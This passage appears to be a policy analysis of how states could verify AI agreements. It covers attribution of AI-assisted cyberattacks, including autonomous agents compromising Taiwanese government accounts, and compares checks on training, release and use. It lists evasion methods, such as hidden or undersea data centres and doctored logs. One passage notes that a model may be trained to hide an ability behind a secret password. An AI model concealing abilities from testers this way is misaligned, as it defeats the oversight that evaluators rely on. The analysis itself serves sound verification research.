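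In one session, the user gave a possible clue to their identity by requesting a CV for a security researcher who had studied at a university in southern China. But the user first gave a birth date that would make the person 19 this year, then an age of 26, according to The Korea Times' *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (2026). Police found that most of the 28 internet addresses in the case served to hide the attacker. A Korean security company later connected a Telegram account from the files to a Chinese group that attacks websites for paying clients. The company cautioned that such links do not prove who hacked the banks, according to The Straits Times' *AI-powered attacks on South Korean financial sectors linked to Chinese DDoS group*. In The Korea Times' *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (2026), Lim Jong-in of Korea University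 warned against blaming China because of a Chinese-language tool, since anyone can download and modify some Chinese models.

The strongest public evidence that Chinese state hackers use Chinese models comes from TeamT5, a Taiwanese security company. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* reports that TeamT5 obtained scripts and logs from groups that it links to the Chinese government. One group wrote attack code with DeepSeek, and another used it to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's domains. TeamT5 said these groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI. It could not always identify the model, and found that another group had used Claude Code inside a Taiwanese technology company. TeamT5's account supports the American claim that Chinese models help state hackers, but writing code and collecting addresses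 is much less than running an intrusion.

In another Taiwanese case, AI did far more of the work. Over four days in July 2026, up to eight AI agents mapped 21 government systems and compromised at least 85 accounts, then turned to the nuclear safety agency and several energy companies. According to Lee, the Israeli company Dream described the attack as nearly autonomous but could not determine which model the attackers had used. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the intrusion but did not say who was behind it.

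China has made a more cautious version of the American complaint. In September its minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a dangerous advance in hacking. According to Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, he did not claim that anyone had used either model against China. The House committee was also warning about a capability when it said Zhipu's latest model could build complete attack programs by itself. Such warnings may justify better defences, but they are not evidence that either state has attacked the other with AI.

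### How much deniability remains

When an operator runs a private model, investigators can still look for evidence in the servers it attacks from, its choice of targets and its working habits. Suppose the investigators at the American water company also found infrastructure that they would expect in 50% of Chinese state attacks but only 5% of others. Together with the DeepSeek model, this would raise the probability that China was responsible from 20% to about 80%. Without identifying the model, they would still reach about 71%. Investigators also traced many of the hackers of 2015, who left no logs with AI companies.

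Attackers also keep their own logs and sometimes expose them, as in the Korean case. *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek* (2026) describes another open folder, found in June 2026, that contained operational logs as well as source code stolen from victims. A disciplined intelligence service, however, may expose nothing.

Hardware limits some attackers more than others. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*. At half a byte per parameter, the model would need 1,400 gigabytes of memory, or 18 chips with 80 gigabytes each. TeamT5 had recorded no attack with Kimi K3 and thought it too expensive for hackers to run. Renting that many chips leaves a customer record, but a government can use its own data centre, and criminals can hijack cloud computers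 or choose a smaller model. The need for hardware is therefore least likely to expose the states that a commitment would bind.

Governments also don't wait for proof that would satisfy a court before accusing another state. France publicly accused Iran 29 days after the refrigerator attack, named three people, summoned the ambassador and threatened further EU sanctions. Reuters could not establish exactly how French officials reached their conclusion. Denial did not protect Iran from the accusation, but an accusation may not change much. Uren (2026), in *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting*, expects Beijing to keep using contractors' networks like QTFY's because they are so useful, despite repeated American disruption.

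Open-weight models therefore add only a little doubt about who carried out an attack. They add almost none about whether a state is answerable for a contractor, because that depends on orders, contracts and payments. Their larger effect is to make it harder to prove that AI ran the attack, which was already the weakest part of the case at the Chinese water company.

A state accused of breaking the infrastructure promise could even admit the intrusion but insist that its officers, not an AI, had typed every command. Most governments would probably rather deny everything, since the admission would make them answer for an ordinary break-in. But if investigators had already proved who was responsible, the denial that an AI typed the commands would be the hardest for them to disprove.

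## How checks on training and release compare

When a state can plausibly deny that AI ran an attack, its rival may prefer to limit which models the state can build or obtain. Much of the research on verifying AI agreements takes this approach. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report, Harack, Trager and colleagues concentrate on how developers make models because they expect rules on development to be easier to verify than rules on use. Their expectation rests on proposals and estimates, since the United States and China have not agreed on any limit on training or release. Promises about use have at least a short record, which includes the 2015 promise on commercial hacking.

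### Turning a training limit into a number of chips

A training limit usually caps the number of calculations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as an addition. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals on AI agreements, four of which set a limit, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The most powerful models of 2024 took about 10²⁵ FLOP to train, according to Wasil and colleagues.

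Satellites cannot see calculations, but calculations take chips and time. The usual yardstick is Nvidia's H100 chip, which can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If a training run achieves 40% of that speed, it will reach each ceiling after roughly these times:

| Ceiling | 100,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 1,000 chips | 100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 289 days | 8 years | 79 years | 790 years |
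| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days | 8 years |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days |

A state would need about 79,000 of these chips to break the highest ceiling within a year, but only about 80 to break the lowest. The lower the ceiling, therefore, the smaller the site inspectors have to look for, from an industrial complex down to a shipping container.

Wasil and colleagues describe ten ways to look for a forbidden data centre or training run. They judge how much more research each method needs and give an example of how a state might evade it.

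| Method | Whose cooperation it needs | How a state might evade it | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial sensing | Nobody's | Build underground, or pump the heat into a large body of water | Already used for similar tasks |
| Whistleblowers | Nobody's | Keep the organisation small and secret | Already used for similar tasks |
| Energy monitoring | Nobody's | Put the data centre inside a power plant | Little work on AI so far |
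| Customs data | Nobody's | Make chips at home, or use old ones | Already used for similar tasks |
| Financial intelligence | Nobody's | Buy through shell companies | Already used for similar tasks |
| Data centre inspections | The inspected state's | Hide hardware or doctor the logs | Expertise exists, but not standards |
| Chip factory inspections | The inspected state's | Hide production lines | Expertise exists, but not standards |
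| AI developer inspections | The inspected state's | Hide code, or use an unregistered organisation | Expertise exists |
| Chip location tracking | Chipmakers' | Alter the chip or fake its location | Needs new hardware |
| Automatic reports from chips | Chipmakers' | Alter the chip's built-in software | Needs new hardware and software |

The last method has a commercial precedent. In 2021 Nvidia sold graphics cards that could detect when their owners were using them to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

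### Counting chips and finding data centres

New chips are easier to count than old ones because few companies can make them. One Dutch company, ASML, builds all the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, and three companies make the high-speed memory they need. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could track each new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and that governments could halt production if the tracking failed.

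Chips already in circulation are a bigger problem. The research organisation Epoch AI counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them, or 78%, to the companies that owned them. It matched only 15% to a particular data centre, but it had looked only for large data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten think further tracing would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for, enough for ten secret clusters of 100,000. Scher and colleagues would also track smuggled chips and set up sting operations to catch people trying to build unmonitored clusters.

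Analysts identify data centres in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and gives off nearly all of it as heat, so it needs large chillers or cooling towers. The building may cover only 2,000 square metres, and few buildings of that size have such equipment. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. An experimental program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. The cooling units for 1,000 chips look like those on a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

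Electricity records can help identify data centres, because a data centre draws nearly the same power day and night. But cryptocurrency mines do too, and the US government has identified 137 of them, with an average capacity of about 75 megawatts. A foreign government would also need the utility's cooperation, or a spy inside it, to see the records.

These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines one of the more unusual hiding places, the seabed. A cluster of 100,000 H100s there would need 150 to 200 megawatts, which an undersea cable could deliver, and the sea would cool it. Satellites probably would not detect the heat except in calm, shallow water.

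Repairs would be much harder. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, 100,000 chips would have one every half hour, and technicians could not reach the seabed to reconnect a loose cable. The builders would also need shipyards that can make pressure vessels and one of the perhaps 20 to 30 ships that can lay the power cable. Both are easy to watch. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would be more likely to hide a data centre underground or disguise it as a factory.

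Koopmanschap and Barten accept that a determined state could have a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the upper end would be hard to conceal. Their threshold for reliable detection comes from a single public study, and intelligence agencies may do better.

### Confirming what the chips computed

Once inspectors have found a data centre, they still need to know what it has been used for, because the same chips can train a new model, run an old one or forecast the weather. Inspectors could check serial numbers and seal the equipment, but there are millions of AI chips, too many to keep examining. Harack and colleagues suggest checking every chip once and then revisiting small samples.

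Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification for rules that cover thousands of chips running for months. Three of the layers rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work. The other three are technical:

- Security features inside the chip would keep a trustworthy trace of the programs it runs.
- Devices on the network cables, which both sides have examined, would record the data passing between chips. Inspectors could compare this traffic with the work the operator declared.
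- Sensors outside the chips would measure quantities such as power use, and a separate set of trusted chips would repeat part of the declared work to see whether it gave the same result.

To repeat part of a training run, inspectors need copies of the model's weights that the developer saved during training. They choose part of the run at random, start from one saved copy and check that the declared data and code produce the next copy. This makes it hard for the developer to pass off one run as another.

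The sensors help inspectors look for work that the developer did not declare. Suppose a data centre with 10,000 chips runs at full power for 30 days, and the declared work accounts for only 80% of what the chips could have done. The missing 20% equals 2,000 chips running for the whole month, or about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is enough to exceed a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, but only a fifth of what a model at 10²⁵ FLOP would need. The operator might reply that the software was inefficient, so inspectors would have to estimate how fast the declared work should have run, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

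In principle, any one of the six layers could verify compliance by itself. But Baker and colleagues expect that a state could get around the technical layers until much more research is done. Their working paper had not been formally peer reviewed.

Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify rules on data centre computing but could after five years of serious effort. A crash programme might cover a few key data centres in about a year, and a wider system would take one to three years of intense work. Monitoring devices outside the chips might take only several months to design and install, whereas new features inside the chips would take several years to spread. For rules on AI-enabled weapons, they rate verification as "very limited" now and "limited" after those five years.

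These estimates depend on political will and on equipment that nobody has tested against a hostile government. The main piece of equipment is a neutral data centre that both states would build and guard together. Each state could send encrypted records there for a program to check without the other state reading them. Harack and colleagues admit that it is not yet clear whether anyone can build such a centre.

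### How governments could check a release limit

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the rival can see the release, download the file and compute its hash, which serves as the model's fingerprint. If the developer had registered the same fingerprint for a model it promised to withhold, the match would show within minutes that it had broken its promise. A small change to the weights gives a different fingerprint, so investigators might instead have to compare how the two models behave. A hosted model is nearly as easy to detect, because the company has to give customers access and a foreign official can pose as a customer.

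Some release limits set conditions, such as requiring developers to test whether a model is useful for building weapons before they offer it widely. Inspectors would then need to know that the test took place and that the released model is the one that passed. Fingerprints can show that the models match if the developer's machines report them reliably. But a model may have been trained to hide an ability from anyone who does not enter a secret password. An honest test would then miss that ability, even if the released model is the one tested.

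A private transfer of a model produces no public file. Moonshot's Kimi K3 takes up about 1,400 gigabytes, which can be sent in 19 minutes over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection or carried by courier on a portable drive. If a Chinese developer gave such a file to a foreign army, or an American contractor to an ally, outsiders would see nothing unusual. Theft is an even harder case, because the developer may not know about it and its government may have kept its promise in good faith.

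Harack and colleagues think it is extremely difficult to prove that nobody has copied a set of data. The most promising method would be to put monitoring devices on every cable leaving the data centre and keep a tamper-proof record of all traffic. That would take as much cooperation as checking a training limit. It would also have to start before the developer finished the model, because a single copy made before monitoring began would defeat it.

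A release limit can therefore look better verified than it is. Suppose outsiders would notice every public release but only 2% of private transfers. If half of all violations were public, they would detect 51% of violations. But a state that wanted to cheat would choose private transfers, so outsiders would detect only 2% of its violations.

### The case that use is harder to verify

The argument for checking training rather than use has four premises:

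1. Training needs large equipment that outsiders can count, while use does not.
2. Forbidden and permitted uses run on the same systems.
3. A forbidden use can start and stop within minutes.
4. An inspection that would settle the question would expose war plans.

All four are true of the human-control promise, but some are much weaker for other promises, and the difference in equipment is shrinking.

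### How much equipment a violation needs

Running a finished model takes far less hardware than training it. Suppose a server with eight chips can write 1,000 words a second. A covert campaign that published 100,000 posts of 50 words each day would need that server for less than an hour and a half a day. The server could sit in any ministry's ordinary data centre, where no satellite could find it and the state would not need to hide it.

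Training may not stay so visible. If better training methods cut the computation needed for a given ability tenfold, a model that used to take 10²⁵ FLOP would take 10²⁴. A site with 1,000 chips, too small for satellites to recognise, could then train it in 29 days instead of 289. Developers can also spread a run over many sites. To be cautious, Harack and colleagues assume that this will lose little efficiency, and they still expect verification to be possible. But their methods can show only what happens on monitored chips. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the ceiling falls, the search for hidden sites is the first part of enforcement to fail.

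Governments can lower the ceiling as methods improve, but each reduction brings more and smaller sites under the rule. A 2023 study estimated that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

But some uses need as much equipment as training. A state that wanted AI to transcribe every telephone call in a rival country, or to run hundreds of thousands of hacking agents at once, might need thousands of chips for months. Baker and colleagues designed their layers to cover deployment on that scale as well as training, so a promise not to run such a system might be about as verifiable as a training limit. Breaking any of the three test promises would take far less equipment. A state could draft the plan for an offensive on one server, and a single intrusion at a water company might need even less.

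### One system, two purposes

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that how hard a technology is to control depends on how easily an outsider can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply it is integrated into the armed forces and the economy. If the uses look alike, inspectors have to look more closely. If the technology is widespread, closer inspection reveals more information unrelated to the agreement. Control is hardest when both are true, which is nearly the case for AI.

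A limit on FLOP avoids the first difficulty because it applies equally to a model for designing medicines and a model for choosing targets. Inspectors need to know only how large the training run was. However, the limit also restricts civilian work that neither government objects to.

Whether a use of AI breaks a commitment usually depends entirely on its purpose. Harack and colleagues give the example of a request to find weaknesses in a computer network, which might come from the network's defenders or from someone planning to attack it. The words, the model and the answer could be identical in both cases. Knowing the purpose is not enough to check the human-control promise, which allows software to plan an offensive and forbids only a launch that no person decided on.

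But this problem comes from the wording of the rule as much as from the stage it covers. If states promised not to train models for hacking, inspectors would have to judge the purpose of a training run, which would be just as hard. If states instead promised not to enter civilian utilities by any means, inspectors would not need to establish what the software did.

### Minutes and weeks

Suppose inspectors could visit a data centre on 18 random days a year, as many inspections as New START allowed each side across all of the other's long-range nuclear forces. They would have about a 78% chance of visiting during a 29-day training run. If someone used the same machines for a ten-minute cyber intrusion, the inspectors would have about a 5% chance of being there that day, and they would still have to look at the right server at the right moment.

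Continuous records would remove the need for luck, but inspectors could not study everything in them. Harack and colleagues propose that operators store a hash of every exchange with a model and that inspectors examine a random sample of the exchanges. This works well against a large violation. If a developer split a forbidden training run into 1,000 jobs and inspectors examined 1% of all jobs, they would almost certainly examine at least one of the 1,000. If a forbidden intrusion took only five requests, the same sampling rate would catch at least one of them about 5% of the time. Harack and colleagues note that even a little use of a model may do serious harm, so inspectors might have to examine a large share of all requests. Most existing techniques for proving that a model gave a particular answer are also many times slower than producing the answer.

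A use commitment is easier to check than a training limit in one respect, because harmful use has victims and the violation itself may start the investigation. If a state uses AI to break into a water company's systems, the break-in leaves logs and a date, and the owner has reason to complain. A secret training run harms nobody, so nobody reports it, and a state could keep the finished model for years before a rival suspected that it existed.

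How much this helps again depends on the promise. The target of an offensive can't tell from the attack who or what ordered it, and a water company can rarely establish from its logs what AI did. If the infrastructure promise covered all intrusions, with or without AI, it could well be easier to check than a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, which a state could break with 80 hidden chips.

### What an inspection would give away

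Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman offer a general explanation in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). Each side needs to see enough of the other's forces to be sure the other is complying, but what it sees may also help it win a war. An agreement is possible only if the transparency one side needs is no more than the other can safely allow. Otherwise, the two states cannot make the agreement even if both want it.

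An inspector who walks through a data centre sees the layout of the building, the racks and the cables, which is roughly what she needs to see, so the visit may expose few other secrets. Harack and colleagues point out that the INF Treaty allowed inspections at much more sensitive places. They advise governments to keep AI hardware away from advanced weapons, so that inspecting the hardware does not reveal the weapons. Armed forces would object that the location of their chips is itself a secret, and Harack and colleagues suggest studying monitored data centres in containers that the owner could move to undisclosed places.

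Military headquarters documents that could show compliance often also contain secrets. To judge whether a general had enough information to decide on an offensive, an inspector has to see that information, including what the army had learned about the enemy and how. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN inspectors partly because he feared that they would learn how his security services protected him and that foreign powers would use this knowledge to attack him. A government with no violation to hide can have the same fear.

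Methods that check data without revealing it might narrow the gap, and Harack and colleagues note that Vaynman and Volpe did not consider them. In the neutral data centre, a program could read the records of an operation and report only whether the state had kept the rule. This is promising for training, where the rule is a number and the program only has to add up calculations. For human control, the program would have to tell a real decision from a formality. Harack and colleagues expect it to be extremely hard to turn such legal requirements into code, and without such a program, people would have to read the records. Each army would also have to send its war plans to a data centre that its rival had helped to build.

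One analysis ranks proving that armed forces used a weapon properly as the most challenging of four approaches to regulating AI-enabled weapons. It would be easier to show that a device lacks the computing power to act alone, or that its software cannot operate the trigger, although states might refuse those inspections too.

### Limits that come too late

A training limit may fail to protect anyone even if everyone can verify it, because it leaves existing models in use, including any open-weight copies that people have already downloaded.

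The people who hold those copies could also improve them by training them a little further, which takes far less computing than training a new model. Scher and colleagues would cap this further training at 10²³ FLOP. A hundred H100s in a single container could reach that cap in 29 days, so such an ambitious rule would be almost impossible to check from outside. A release limit has the same weakness after the first leak, because inspectors can verify that a developer is still withholding a model even though its rivals already have it.

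Governments could therefore be very confident that a rival was keeping a limit on training and still learn nothing about the danger that worried them. A limit on training is most useful for abilities that no model has yet. Once an ability has spread, a use commitment is the only one of the three that still covers the harm, even though evidence that a state is keeping it is usually weaker.

| | Training limit | Release limit | Use commitment |
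|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders observe | Chips, buildings, heat and power; with access, the work the chips did | Public files and services; with access, traffic leaving the data centre | The harm, and sometimes traces of the software; with access, records of the decision |
| Cooperation needed | None to find large sites; inspections and monitoring devices to learn what they computed | None for a public release; monitoring of every copy to rule out a private one | None to discover most attacks; military or intelligence records to learn who or what decided |
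| Likely delay | Months of warning while a large site is under construction; possibly years for a small hidden one | Minutes to days for a public release; perhaps never for a private transfer or theft | Often hours or days to notice the harm; months or years to assign responsibility, and perhaps never to establish what AI did |
| Main error | Missing a small or hidden site | Taking the absence of a public file as proof that nobody has a copy | Proving the attack but misjudging the part that AI played |
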